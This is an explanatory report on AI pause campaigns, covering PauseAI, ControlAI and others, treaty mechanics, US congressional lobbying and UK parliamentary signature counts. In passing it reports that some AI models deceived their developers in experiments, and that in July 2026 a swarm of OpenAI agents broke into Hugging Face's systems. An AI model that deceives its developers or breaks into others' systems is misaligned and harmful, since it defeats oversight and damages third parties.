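# Pause campaigns, legislators and the feasibility of a binding international AI treaty

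## What pause campaigns ask for and what makes a treaty binding

A pause campaign is an organised effort to get governments to stop development of the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Some campaigns ask for a temporary halt, some for a halt until developers meet stated safety conditions, and others for a permanent ban. Campaigners mainly fear that a company will build a system that people cannot control, and that human extinction could follow. Most ultimately want an international treaty, because a halt in one country would leave developers elsewhere free to continue.

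### Frontier AI, computation and superintelligence

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. GPT-4 was a frontier model when OpenAI released it in March 2023, but it is now far behind the frontier.

A model of this kind is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Developers train it by feeding it text and other data and repeatedly adjusting the parameters to improve its predictions. Engineers measure the arithmetic this takes in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single operation such as an addition or a multiplication. A common rule of thumb puts the total at six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (fragments of words) in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 17 trillion training tokens therefore takes about 10²⁵ FLOP. At 40% of its rated speed, one Nvidia H100, a chip widely used for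 this work, would need roughly 800 years to do that much arithmetic. Ten thousand of them would need about a month.

Campaigners like to write rules in terms of training compute because an inspector can estimate it before anyone knows what the finished model can do. The volunteer group PauseAI (2024) wants to halt training of systems "more powerful than GPT-4", which it defines as those that use more than 10²⁵ FLOP of training, have more than a trillion parameters, or are likely to exceed GPT-4's capabilities. Compute thresholds like this one become outdated. Applied today, it would stop the training of models well behind the current frontier, and PauseAI itself expects better hardware and algorithms to cut the cost of training a potentially superintelligent model to a few thousand dollars.

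Superintelligence usually means AI that exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, but ControlAI, a group that briefs lawmakers, defines it as AI "more powerful than any individual, any company, or any nation", which is based more on power than on intellect. Neither definition gives inspectors anything to measure, which is probably why treaty drafters tend to regulate large training runs.

An American official who promotes "super intelligence" may now mean nothing that a campaigner would want to ban. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an executive order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", as the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced. The text reproduced in Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* defines the new term exactly as US law already defines "artificial intelligence", as machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations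 or decisions, which includes film recommenders. Trump later called people who still say "AI" the enemy, although Scribner (2026) pointed out in *Trump* that his own White House still used the term.

### The organisations

PauseAI began in 2023 as a group of volunteers and has been a Dutch foundation since February 2024. According to PauseAI's *Legal Information*, donations, merchandise and grants fund its work, and its board members receive no salary. Its volunteers hold protests, write to politicians and sometimes meet them. *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, a funding appeal by da Rui and Fournes, puts PauseAI's total spending at under $600,000 over three years, in more than 15 countries. PauseAI US is a separate organisation with its own leadership and a paid core staff. Its director, Elmore, budgeted $260,000 a year for salaries in *AMA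 PauseAI US needs money ask founder exec dir Holly Elmore*.

ControlAI works mostly through professional staff. It is a nonprofit company in the UK and a 501(c)(4) in the United States, a tax status that allows far more lobbying than ordinary charities may do. By its own count, it has briefed more than 300 lawmakers in the US, the UK, Canada and Germany since November 2024. It wants an international prohibition on superintelligence. *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget*, by its leaders Miotti, Amadori and Alfour, estimates that $50 million a year would give the organisation "a concrete chance" of achieving this within a few years. The estimate comes from people raising money for the organisation, and there is no track record to check it against.

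The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a donor-funded nonprofit in California, drafts treaties. Its researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares wrote the 2025 bestseller *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, whose website carries *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence* (Scher, 2025) summarises MIRI's proposal as an international body that would monitor AI development, enforce a ban on large-scale training and restrict research.

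The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is best known for open letters signed by scientists and celebrities across the political spectrum, and it also gives grants. FLI names Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, as by far its largest donor. It states that it takes no money from Big Tech or from companies that seek to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at roughly human level in all areas. The funding of these groups overlaps, so they are not quite independent sources of support for the message they share. FLI recommended a grant of $200,000 for *PauseAI US* (2026), and Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype who sits on FLI's board, also backs ControlAI, according to Particle's *More Than 100 UK Lawmakers Urge Binding Controls on Frontier AI*.

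Stop the AI Race and Stop AI both concentrate on protest. Michaël Trazzi, a French film-maker and former AI safety researcher, founded Stop the AI Race, which holds demonstrations outside company offices. Stop AI practises civil resistance and wants a permanent ban. Its co-founder Guido Reichstadter spent 30 days on hunger strike outside the offices of the AI company Anthropic in September 2025. Police had earlier arrested him for chaining OpenAI's doors shut. Reichstadter met his fellow activist Sam Kirchner through PauseAI. Both were interested in direct action, which PauseAI does not allow (Morgan, 2026, *Inside the AI resistance*).

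### Three different demands

The mildest demand is for companies to agree to a conditional pause. While Reichstadter fasted in San Francisco, Trazzi did the same outside Google DeepMind in London. *Activists launch hunger strikes outside Anthropic and DeepMind offices* (Thubron, 2025) reported that Trazzi wanted DeepMind's chief executive to say the company would release no more frontier models if the other leading laboratories also stopped. A company that makes this promise gives up nothing until its rivals join, so the promise is easy to make but has no effect if one rival refuses. In March 2026, Stop the AI Race took a similar demand to Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI.

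By contrast, Anthropic announced two delays of its own on 30 November 2026. According to Phillips (2026), in *Call Me A Radical*, chief executive Dario Amodei wrote that the company would delay the main training phase of its next model by at least six weeks and would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model in research on its successors. Anthropic chose both periods, and no outside body enforces them.

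A national moratorium is a law by which one country forbids the work on its own territory. PauseAI argues that individual countries should act at once, the United States above all, since nearly all the leading companies are there. The American bill of September 2026 proposes one. According to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), it would ban superintelligence outright and pause other advanced AI until new federal safety rules are in place. A ban on superintelligence could leave companies free to improve less capable models, depending on where the law draws the line, while a pause on all advanced AI would affect their ordinary product development.

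An international ban binds many states to forbid the same thing. PauseAI wants every member of the United Nations to sign one, and an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, to approve large training runs and new deployments. But a treaty need not contain a ban. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes a conditional treaty, under which a network of national AI safety institutes would audit developers and could pause a project if they judged its risks unacceptable. According to the summary in *New AI safety treaty paper out*, the United States and China would both have to be parties.

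These distinctions matter when counting supporters, because even statements from the same organisation can ask for different things. More than 100 UK parliamentarians back ControlAI's *Campaign Statement*, which calls for "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems" but not for a ban. ControlAI's Canadian statement calls for an international regime to prohibit superintelligence.

### From the 2023 letter to December 2026

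In March 2023 FLI published an open letter that called on AI laboratories to halt training of the most powerful systems for six months. More than 1,100 people soon signed it, but the companies did not stop (Semafor, *New petition calls for ban on AI “superintelligence”*, 2025). In November 2023, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) presented a draft treaty for a worldwide moratorium on training above a set amount of computation. Miotti is the founder of ControlAI.

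On 22 October 2025, FLI published the Statement on Superintelligence, whose signatories included the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry and Donald Trump's former aide Steve Bannon. According to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025), they called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably". The statement would stop less AI development than the 2023 letter but for much longer, because it replaces the letter's end date with a condition that scientists agree, which they may never do.

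Street protests grew in 2026 from a very low base. About 300 people marched in London in February, compared with a few dozen at a PauseAI protest the previous summer, according to Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*. MIRI published a draft agreement in May, and legislators introduced bills in London and Washington in September. In November Stop the AI Race changed its target, calling on Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, to negotiate a treaty banning superintelligence when they met in Shenzhen. Between 100 and 150 people came to its San Francisco rally, depending on the report, and hundreds marched in London that month. On 2 December Senator Bernie Sanders called AI a "national emergency" on the Senate floor. He plans to reintroduce his bill in January, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026).

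### Declarations, accords and treaties in force

Governments and companies have announced several agreements on AI since 2023, and the word "agreement" covers very different commitments.

In a political declaration, governments state shared views or intentions. The standard example in AI is the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, in which the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, acknowledged at a British summit that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm. They took on no legal duty, and a government that ignores the text faces at most political consequences.

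A voluntary accord contains promises about conduct, but it also lacks legal force. Leaders of large American AI companies signed one at the White House in September 2026. Mediafax's *Donald Trump, delir pe tema inteligenței artificiale* describes it as self-regulation, with no government intervention to limit new models. A company can abandon such a promise, and its competitors cannot take it to court for doing so.

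A treaty is a written agreement between states under international law, and it becomes binding in stages. Negotiators settle the text and governments sign it. Where a treaty requires ratification, signing only obliges a state not to undermine the treaty's purpose, and the state consents to be bound later, when it ratifies. In the United States, the president can ratify a treaty only after two thirds of the senators present have approved it, which means 67 votes if all 100 attend. Presidents can also conclude executive agreements without that vote, though a successor can often drop those more easily. The treaty must also enter into force, which usually happens once a set number of states, or certain named states, have ratified it. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in 1996 but has never entered into force, because several of the 44 states whose ratification it requires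 have not ratified it.

Even in force, an AI treaty would bind only the states that joined it. It would normally reach companies through national law, so each party would have to pass and enforce its own ban. No world police force punishes breaches, and many arms treaties let a party withdraw after giving notice (three months for the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty). In practice, parties keep to such agreements mostly because they are confident they would catch any cheating in time to respond.

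### The main objection, and the route to a treaty

Opponents of a pause most often cite competition. Trump has said that whoever wins the AI race wins everything, and that America is ahead. If advanced AI brings decisive economic or military power and a rival would keep building it, a country that stops gives that power to the rival.

Campaigners accept that a country that pauses alone may lose ground to its rivals. "If only the US slows down, China gets the lead", the protester Zack M. Davis argued in San Francisco, according to Enikos' *«Stop The AI Race»*. He made the same point about Anthropic and OpenAI, and concluded that only a treaty would work. PauseAI likewise does not expect countries to hold back for long while others continue. The disagreement is over whether rivals can bind each other. Da Rui and Fournes reply that the belief in an unstoppable race is self-fulfilling, since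 it is a major reason nobody tries to stop it. Their argument has some force where governments refuse to talk because they expect refusal, but it does not address the fear of secret cheating, which only verification could settle.

The campaigns' route to a treaty has five links, and each can fail in its own way.

1. A constituent or a professional campaigner meets a legislator, or more often a member of staff. The meeting may change nothing.
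2. The legislator takes a public position. Many who agree in private will not: Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament, told PauseAI that she shared its view but needed more public support.
3. The legislature passes a law or presses the government to negotiate. Most bills die. In Britain, Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes, bills from individual members very rarely become law.
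4. Governments negotiate, sign and ratify. One major power that stays out could defeat the purpose.
5. Inspectors check compliance. They may miss a hidden training run.

The order is not rigid. A president can open talks without any act of Congress, and the November protesters addressed Trump and Xi directly.

ControlAI and PauseAI differ on the main obstacle to getting legislators to act. ControlAI's staff stress that most lawmakers have never heard of superintelligence or its risks, so they supply briefings. Da Rui and Fournes imagine a legislator who hears an excellent briefing from ControlAI and believes it, but does nothing because no voter has raised the subject. They want organised voters to make action politically safe. They also concede that voters alone would not deliver a pause. In their view, it would also require agreement among elites, political will in several major powers,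 a technical framework ready for use and, most likely, a triggering event.

PauseAI US seeks a treaty but, according to its fundraising page, *PauseAI US*, expects most of its effect to come from moving the "Overton window", the range of policies that politicians and the public treat as acceptable. That shift would make milder safety laws easier to pass. By that standard, a campaign can fail at the fourth link and still have been worth the money. This claim is harder to test than the treaty plan because a mild safety law might have passed without the campaign.

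## How volunteer groups lobby members of the US Congress

The first step in that route, a meeting with a legislator's office, requires little more than a volunteer's time. Anyone who lives in one of the 50 states can approach three offices, those of their House representative and their two senators. PauseAI's *US Lobbying Guide* explains the whole process to readers with no political experience. Its author, Felix De Simone, is the organising director of PauseAI US and lobbies Congress for the group.

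### Choosing an office and getting a meeting

To request a meeting, a volunteer uses the form on the legislator's website if there is one, and otherwise emails or phones. PauseAI suggests calling if two weeks pass without an answer, and allowing four to six weeks between the first request and the meeting. It also recommends meeting at least a week or two before any vote the volunteer hopes to influence. The volunteer would therefore need to send the request five to eight weeks before the vote, which is difficult because Congress often schedules votes at shorter notice.

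Members of Congress have an office in Washington and at least one in their home district. District staff mostly help residents with problems such as a delayed passport, while Washington staff work on policy. PauseAI considers reaching the right staff more important than meeting in person, so it ranks a visit to the Washington office first, a video call with that office second, and a visit to the district office third. In PauseAI's experience, Democratic offices agree to video calls more readily than Republican ones, so volunteers who live far from Washington will probably find it easier to reach Democrats.

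Before the meeting, the volunteer looks up what the legislator has said about AI, which committees they sit on and which bills they have supported. PauseAI recommends linking AI to the legislator's existing priorities, for example by discussing job losses with someone who cares about labour. This makes the legislator more likely to listen, but one persuaded by the argument about jobs may back retraining schemes and never consider a pause.

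By contrast, the one-page *Meeting Cheat Sheet* advises volunteers not to change their message for each audience. Torres shares the sheet in *Congressional Briefing Printouts*, along with a four-page briefing to leave with congressional offices. The sheet borrows lessons from ControlAI and points users to Democracy in Practice, which trains citizens to meet legislators about existential risk from AI (the risk of human extinction or a comparable catastrophe).

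### Why staff attend, and what they can do

Volunteers will probably meet a member's staff rather than the member. A House member represents about 760,000 people, spends much of the week in votes and committees, and can employ at most 18 permanent staff. Legislative assistants, who handle policy, each cover many subjects and may know little about AI. Even a confirmed appointment with a member can fall through. Representative Veronica Escobar of Texas was due to meet PauseAI US volunteers in April 2026, but she had to vote and only came in briefly to say hello.

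Staff cannot commit the member to anything. PauseAI warns that when visitors ask whether the member will co-sponsor a bill, staff will usually say that they cannot speak for the member but will follow up. They can still write up the request, recommend a response, consult the committee that handles the bill and draft a letter or a question for a hearing. They also largely decide how much of the visitor's material the member sees. A sympathetic aide can therefore help, although the member may still refuse.

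### The half-hour

A meeting lasts about 30 minutes. PauseAI's guide allots five minutes to introductions, ten to the problem, five to the request and ten to questions for the staff. The volunteer describes recent progress in AI, then the danger, then a personal reason for caring about it. In the guide's example, a parent fears for their son's future. A professional lobbyist can explain the danger at least as well, but cannot speak as a worried voter from the district.

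Volunteers then make their request, which PauseAI wants to be specific. In its sample request, they ask the member to co-sponsor a bill requiring outside evaluations of AI systems above a certain level of capability, which is much milder than the pause PauseAI demands in public. Da Rui and Fournes argue that a movement needs one clear demand and cannot rally behind a carefully hedged set of policies. In a private meeting, however, an existing bill is useful because the office can say yes or no to it, and the public list of co-sponsors will show the answer. A volunteer with no bill to support might ask the member to make AI safety a priority and talk to colleagues about it, but members can easily agree to this and volunteers have almost no way to check whether they do it.

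In the last ten minutes, the volunteer asks about the member's views on technology, other activity in Congress and priorities for the session. The answers help in choosing the next request.

The *Meeting Cheat Sheet* divides the time differently. After a short opening, the volunteer spends five minutes on who is worried, using a list of scientists and other well-known people who have signed a statement on extinction risk, before explaining the technology and possible solutions. No time is set aside for a personal story. This plan suits a volunteer who feels unqualified, because they can rely on the signatories' authority, but it makes the meeting more like one that a professional could hold.

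The sheet also has replies to a dozen or so objections, and at least one reply is wrong. If a staffer says that experts disagree, the volunteer is supposed to answer that they disagree only about the size and timing of the danger, and that even the lowest estimates are 10%. In a 2023 survey of nearly 2,800 AI researchers, the median estimate of the chance of extinction or a similar disaster was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question, so many researchers gave figures below 10%. A staffer who knows this may stop trusting the rest of the briefing.

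Before leaving, the volunteer hands over a two-page summary. The volunteer should send a thank-you message repeating the request immediately after the meeting, then another email two weeks later. If there is something new to discuss, they should hold a second meeting at least four weeks after the first.

### PauseCon, April 2026

PauseAI US tried this method on a larger scale at PauseCon, held in Washington from 11 to 14 April 2026. In its announcement, the group called PauseCon its first nationwide conference on grassroots lobbying and planned for participants to meet with all of their House and Senate offices. Volunteers trained on Sunday and visited Congress on Monday and Tuesday. On Monday afternoon they also held a demonstration outside the Capitol, for which PauseAI had promised a full police permit.

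De Simone arranged meetings for at least 60 people, according to a participant who works at MIRI. It is unclear how many offices they reached. Some offices did not give them appointments, so volunteers dropped in to leave papers and collect contact details.

The organisers told volunteers to begin by asking the member to support a global treaty, centred on the United States and China, to halt frontier AI development, and to make a public statement about the risk of extinction. As a compromise, volunteers could ask for support for the AI Risk Evaluation Act, a bill from the Republican senator Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal that would require developers of advanced AI to take part in a federal evaluation programme. Volunteers also asked members of the foreign affairs and commerce committees for a hearing on extinction risk. These requests were bolder than the sample request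 in PauseAI's guide, which was close to the compromise at PauseCon.

At the training, Elmore, the director of PauseAI US, gave a talk in favour of moralising, confrontational advocacy, but the lobbying workshop taught volunteers to speak politely and professionally. The movement is divided over tone. *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US* records that the international PauseAI no longer endorses the American group, and people discussing the break argued over how harshly to judge those who build advanced AI. Congressional staff who look up one organisation may easily find the other.

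The recorded results are small. The participant from MIRI, who attended meetings with several Democratic offices, thought that the staff asked good questions and that the visits had made progress, but admitted that this was hard to judge because staff are expected to be polite to everyone. Some volunteers from New Jersey gained possible introductions to at least two more offices. The Democrats they met had little influence over Republican-controlled committees, which weakened any request for a hearing. The recorded results include no public statements or new co-sponsors, though few could be expected from a few days of first meetings.

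### A local coalition in Pittsburgh

Volunteers who live near a congressional office can follow up more easily because they can keep returning. Max Blair, an oboist in the Pittsburgh Symphony, founded the Pittsburgh AI Safety Coalition in February 2026. He argued in a local op-ed that only a mass movement on the scale of the campaign for nuclear disarmament could change the course of AI development, and that it could start in Pittsburgh, which presents itself as an AI hub.

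The coalition recruits existing local organisations instead of individual activists. Its founder assumed he would need at least 15 of them before a congressional office took him seriously. The League of Women Voters of Greater Pittsburgh and the local musicians' union joined early, but recruitment then slowed. He went to his first meeting anyway and found that the small coalition had enough credibility.

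Unlike De Simone, he begins with an in-person meeting at the district office, because he thinks it makes a better first impression. He uses the meeting to get contact details for the Washington aide who covers AI. Offices often offer him a date within a week, although some have taken much longer to reply.

The first aide he met was already worried about extinction risk and had been urging the member of Congress to take it more seriously. Each time, the member answered that constituents would have to show it was a top priority for them. This fits da Rui and Fournes' view that a good briefing is not enough without voter support. It also suggests that the coalition was useful mainly as evidence of local concern, since the aide did not need persuading.

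The founder asked the member to work towards an international treaty, and offered MIRI's draft as a model while leaving the details to policy experts. He also asked for a nonbinding resolution in which the House or Senate would say that the United States should work with other countries towards a treaty on frontier AI. He thought the resolution would show China that Americans were willing to cooperate, and show campaigners which politicians were on their side.

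In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Because the coalition already had a contact in the office, its founder could quickly send reliable coverage of the incident. This led to a longer meeting with the legislative assistant responsible for AI, who has welcomed further updates. A volunteer who made a first request for a meeting after the break-in might have waited weeks for one.

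This work took him between two and six hours a week, or roughly 50 to 150 hours over six months. He now has a continuing relationship with the staff of one House member. He reports no law or public statement as a result, and stresses that his early results come from a single case. With hindsight, he believes he could go from founding a coalition to a first meeting in about a month. Others may find it harder, particularly if their local aide has never thought about the subject. PauseAI US asks the volunteers who lead its local groups for five to ten hours a week.

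### The case against an arms race

Many congressional offices bring up China. De Simone spends much of his time in meetings arguing against the "arms race" view that the United States must build AGI before China does, which he considers a serious threat to AI policy. By January 2025 he had spoken to 16 offices across both parties, favoring members of relevant committees. People in these offices were often hearing about loss of control over AI for the first time.

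He first argues that a country that built superintelligent AI could not control it, and that the system would endanger everyone, including the people who built it. He therefore compares it to a doomsday device rather than to a weapon that one side can own. In his view, coming first would bring no advantage, and both countries would be better off if neither built it. He then argues that an agreement could work, citing nuclear non-proliferation as a precedent and listing ways to check compliance, such as tracking chips, detecting large training runs and building reporting mechanisms into the hardware.

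The argument is strong if its first claim is true. But an official who thinks the first country to build superintelligence has an even chance of controlling it may fear a Chinese system under Chinese control as much as an accident, and racing can then look reasonable despite the risk. The argument also applies less well to systems that come before superintelligence. Armies and companies can control these well enough to benefit from them, so a lead has some value, and a pause on all frontier AI would give it up. Campaigners can reply that nobody knows in advance which training run will produce the uncontrollable system. That is a reason to stop early, but a government would have to accept a certain loss now to avoid an uncertain one.

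With sceptical offices, De Simone presents a pause as support for safe innovation and compares AI with aviation and nuclear power, which governments already regulate. At PauseCon, the campaigner Connor Leahy said a hostile aide had asked him whether his side wanted China to win. Leahy replied that it would obviously be foolish for the US to stop alone and that the US and China should negotiate, as the superpowers did in the Cold War. The aide reportedly became more interested. The *Meeting Cheat Sheet* suggests a treaty that takes effect only when enough countries have joined. No country would then have to stop first, but the fear of secret cheating would remain.

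De Simone also thinks the lobbying matters even where it wins no support for a pause, because otherwise offices would hear only from people who favour a race. He had reason to worry, since in November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to develop AGI.

### What US law allows

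American law sets different rules for volunteers, charities and paid lobbyists, and volunteers have the most freedom. The First Amendment protects the right to petition the government, and people who lobby without pay do not have to register, however often they do it.

PauseAI US is a 501(c)(3) charity, so donors can deduct their gifts from taxable income. In exchange, lobbying may not form a "substantial part" of its activities, a term the law does not define. A charity that wants a clear limit can choose one based on spending instead. It may then spend on lobbying up to 20% of the first $500,000 of its annual expenditure on charitable purposes, and a smaller share of anything above that, to a maximum of $1 million. At most a quarter of this allowance can go on grassroots lobbying, which urges the public to contact legislators, rather than direct lobbying, in which the charity makes its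 own request to legislators or their staff. A charity that overspends pays a 25% tax on the excess and can lose its exempt status if it does so persistently. Unpaid work does not count towards the limit because it costs the charity nothing, but staff time spent organising volunteers to lobby does count.

In 2024, its first year, PauseAI US spent $249,095, including $21,752 on lobbying, according to the copy of its tax return published by Siviq, a database of nonprofits. If it had chosen the spending limit, it would have been well within its overall allowance of a little under $50,000, of which up to about $12,500 could go to grassroots lobbying. The $21,752 covers both direct and grassroots lobbying, so it is unclear whether the group stayed within the grassroots limit, which matters more to an organisation that works through volunteers.

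Some of the requests at PauseCon may not count as lobbying. Under the spending rules, lobbying means taking a position on specific legislation, and a treaty counts as legislation only once the president's representatives have begun negotiating it with other countries. The most ambitious demand was a treaty to halt frontier AI, but nobody was negotiating one in April 2026, so a charity could probably ask members to support it without using its lobbying allowance. The same was probably true of asking them to speak publicly about extinction, but asking them to support the AI Risk Evaluation Act was lobbying.

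The Lobbying Disclosure Act requires registration only for paid lobbying. An employee counts as a lobbyist if they make more than one lobbying contact and spend at least 20% of their working time for the employer on lobbying over three months. The employer must register them if it also expects to spend more than $16,000 on lobbying in a quarter. The threshold was $14,000 in 2024, so PauseAI US may have stayed below it that year even with De Simone working in Washington.

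A charity also may not support or oppose candidates for office. Volunteers can tell a member that they will base their own votes on AI policy, but they should not threaten electoral consequences on behalf of PauseAI US. ControlAI, as a 501(c)(4), may do some election work.

### What an outsider can check

By October 2026, PauseAI US claimed 194 meetings with lawmakers, more than 5,000 calls and emails, and over 50 local groups in 25 states. If each meeting had been with a different congressional office, the group would have reached over a third of the offices of Congress's 535 voting members. It has probably reached fewer, since it encourages repeat visits. Most of the meetings were presumably with staff rather than the lawmakers themselves.

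The group also states that 500 calls from its supporters went towards "successfully preventing AI regulation preemption", meaning a federal law to override state rules on AI. Callers reported their own calls through the group's online form, so the total could be too low or too high. The group's share of the credit is also doubtful, because governors, state attorneys general and many larger organisations opposed preemption too. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove one preemption proposal from a budget bill.

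Outsiders have few ways to check claims about meetings with congressional offices. Members of Congress do not have to publish their calendars, and the Freedom of Information Act does not cover them. Registered lobbyists file quarterly reports that list bills, issues and the chambers or agencies they contacted, but not the individual members. The Pittsburgh coalition's founder does not name the House member whose staff he meets, perhaps to protect the relationship, so outsiders cannot ask the office for its account of the meetings.

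Members' public actions are much easier to follow. Anyone can look up who has co-sponsored a bill, and when, or search for a member's statements on extinction. A list of the offices PauseAI US visited, with dates, would let outsiders see whether those members later acted more often than others. A difference would not prove that the meetings worked, because volunteers tend to visit offices that agree to see them, and those offices may already have been sympathetic. Field experiments avoid this problem by choosing at random which offices to contact.

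## How ControlAI briefs parliamentarians and what it has obtained

ControlAI pays staff to brief legislators, work that PauseAI US mostly leaves to volunteers. Leticia García Martínez, who leads this work in Britain, counts 140 first briefings between September 2024 and February 2026 in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*. Parliamentarians attended 126 of them, and only aides came to the other 14. About 42% of the briefings were with MPs, the elected members of the House of Commons, and 35% were with peers, the mostly unelected members of the House of Lords. The rest were with members of the devolved legislatures in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland.

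### From a cold email to a request

ControlAI had no contacts in Parliament when it started. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez explains that she first looked for parliamentarians with a known interest in AI. This was slow, so she began writing to parliamentarians regardless of their interests, and more of them agreed to meet than she had expected. If someone does not reply, she keeps writing, assuming her email got lost in a full inbox. At the end of each meeting, she asks which colleague she should talk to next.

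Many parliamentarians have nobody to research AI for them. An MP typically employs three to five people, many of whom deal mainly with constituents' problems, and some peers have no staff. García Martínez estimated in May 2025 that 80–85% of the parliamentarians she met were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from using chatbots such as ChatGPT for simple tasks.

The first briefing takes about 45 minutes, and two ControlAI staff usually attend. They raise extinction early. García Martínez thinks politicians will not believe a policy adviser who simply announces that AI could wipe out humanity, so she hands over a one-sentence statement from 2023 in which AI scientists and the heads of leading AI companies called the risk of extinction a global priority, and lets the politician read the list of signatories. She then explains why these people are worried. Developers train AI systems rather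 than writing them line by line, so even they understand little of how a model works, and in experiments some models have deceived their developers. Finally, she compares AI with bridges, medicines and aircraft, whose makers must show that their products are safe before the public uses them.

She keeps these arguments simple so that politicians can repeat them, since few will speak in public about something they cannot explain. Some object that technology executives exaggerate the danger to attract investment. ControlAI answers that Geoffrey Hinton left Google to speak freely, and that some employees risked losing millions of dollars in shares to issue similar warnings. This is good evidence that the warnings are sincere, though the experts could still be wrong. Another parliamentarian assumed that a company's board would stop any project that was too dangerous, and one aide thought ChatGPT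 was only useful for chicken recipes, which the aide considered mediocre.

The briefer ends the meeting by asking the parliamentarian to sign ControlAI's campaign statement. García Martínez treats the answer as the best measure of how the briefing went, because parliamentarians are too polite to say that it wasted their time.

### What a signatory agrees to

The statement begins with the view of Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". It then contrasts useful specialised AI with superintelligent systems, which it describes as a threat to national and global security. It asks Britain to keep its promise to introduce binding regulation. To support it, an MP or peer only has to email ControlAI and let the group display their name and photograph.

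The statement commits signatories to very little. It does not mention a ban, and signatories do not promise to vote for a bill. The sentence about extinction only reports what others have said, so it is true whatever the signatory believes. The boldest part is the claim about security, which signatories make in their own name. Labour's 2024 manifesto had already promised binding regulation of the most powerful models, so Labour MPs who sign are asking their own government to keep its promise.

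Signing still carries some political risk, since an opponent could mock an MP for worrying about human extinction. Peers face less of this risk, and they make up about half of the Westminster signatories.

Some signatories also want Britain to build more AI. Baroness Berger, a Labour peer and leading figure in the campaign, told Ahmed (2026), in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, that success would mean serious investment in British AI as well as formal recognition of superintelligence as a security threat, with guardrails. These views are compatible, but signatories should not all be counted as supporters of a general pause.

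ControlAI argues for a prohibition in later conversations, once parliamentarians know the subject better. After one parliamentarian interrupted a briefing to say they could go home "very aware" and still not know how to help, the group now also advises on debates, amendments and legislation. By February 2026, however, García Martínez had held only about a dozen follow-up meetings, compared with 140 first briefings, so much of the later work must have happened by email or through her colleagues.

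Supporters also pressure their legislators by email, using an online tool that helps them write the messages. British subscribers to ControlAI's mailing list had sent more than 10,000 emails by May 2026, and these alone led to an estimated five to ten signatures. The emails may also have helped indirectly, for example by making MPs more willing to accept a briefing, but they do not explain most of the signatures.

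### How many have signed

The fullest count is in an assessment of the campaign that lgonza and a co-author published on the Effective Altruism Forum. By 5 May 2026, 125 parliamentarians had signed, 93 at Westminster and 32 in the devolved legislatures, and ControlAI had held more than 160 meetings. Westminster has 650 MPs and roughly 800 peers, so about 6% of its members had signed. The assessment's figure of 8.9% for "all parliamentarians" is too high, because 125 is 8.9% of about 1,400, and the two Westminster houses alone have more members than that.

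The assessment by lgonza puts ControlAI's conversion rate at 48.5%, excluding people who signed by email without a meeting or had made up their minds before it began. Dividing all 125 signatories by the 160 meetings gives 78%, but this is not the share of people ControlAI persuaded, because it includes those signatories and because some meetings were repeat visits. At a rate of 48.5%, 160 meetings would produce at most 78 signatures, so more than 40 of the signatories probably came by another route. Emails from supporters account for only a few of these, and colleagues who had already signed may have recruited many of the others.

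Even 48.5% probably overstates how persuasive the briefings are. Parliamentarians who accept an invitation are likely to be more worried about AI than those who ignore it, and some would have signed if ControlAI had simply sent them the text. The 6% figure for Westminster is too low as a measure of persuasion, because most members never had a briefing. Without a comparable group that ControlAI asked to sign but did not brief, nobody can say how much difference the 45-minute briefings made.

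García Martínez says the first ten signatures were the hardest, because early supporters took the greatest risk. After 40 or 50, signatories began introducing their colleagues, and in early 2026 she wrote that the message was spreading "faster and faster". The totals support this for 2025 but not for 2026. By mid-May 2025, about a third of the roughly 70 parliamentarians she had briefed had signed, or about 25 people. The total then grew by about 11 a month, passing 100 in December, and by about five a month after that, reaching 125 in May 2026.

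Growth seems to have remained slow. Ahmed reported more than 125 signatories in late July 2026, and ControlAI's website, *Superintelligent AI*, still gave that figure in August. The most willing people may already have signed, or staff may have shifted from collecting names to working on policy. Scotland and Wales also held elections two days after the May count, so some signatories from their parliaments may no longer hold office.

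### Comparison with other campaigns

The assessment compares ControlAI with eight other British campaigns. It discloses that both writers belong to Torchbearer Community, which ControlAI staff helped to found and which works with ControlAI, and that they let ControlAI comment on a draft. The figures for ControlAI come from ControlAI's impact report, its website and conversations with its staff. Anyone can check the list of signatories, but not the number of meetings or the conversion rate.

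Seven of the eight campaigns recruited politicians. The eighth, by Greenpeace, collected 223,737 pledges from voters. The annual rates below are simple averages.

| Campaign | What politicians did | Number | Period | Per year | Full-time parliamentary staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | Signed a statement on AI | 125 parliamentarians | 16 months | 94 | About 3 |
| Zero Hour | Backed a climate and nature bill | 246 MPs and peers | 5.5 years | 45 | 1–2 |
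| People's Pledge | Backed a referendum on the EU | 87 MPs | 1 year | 87 | 3–5 |
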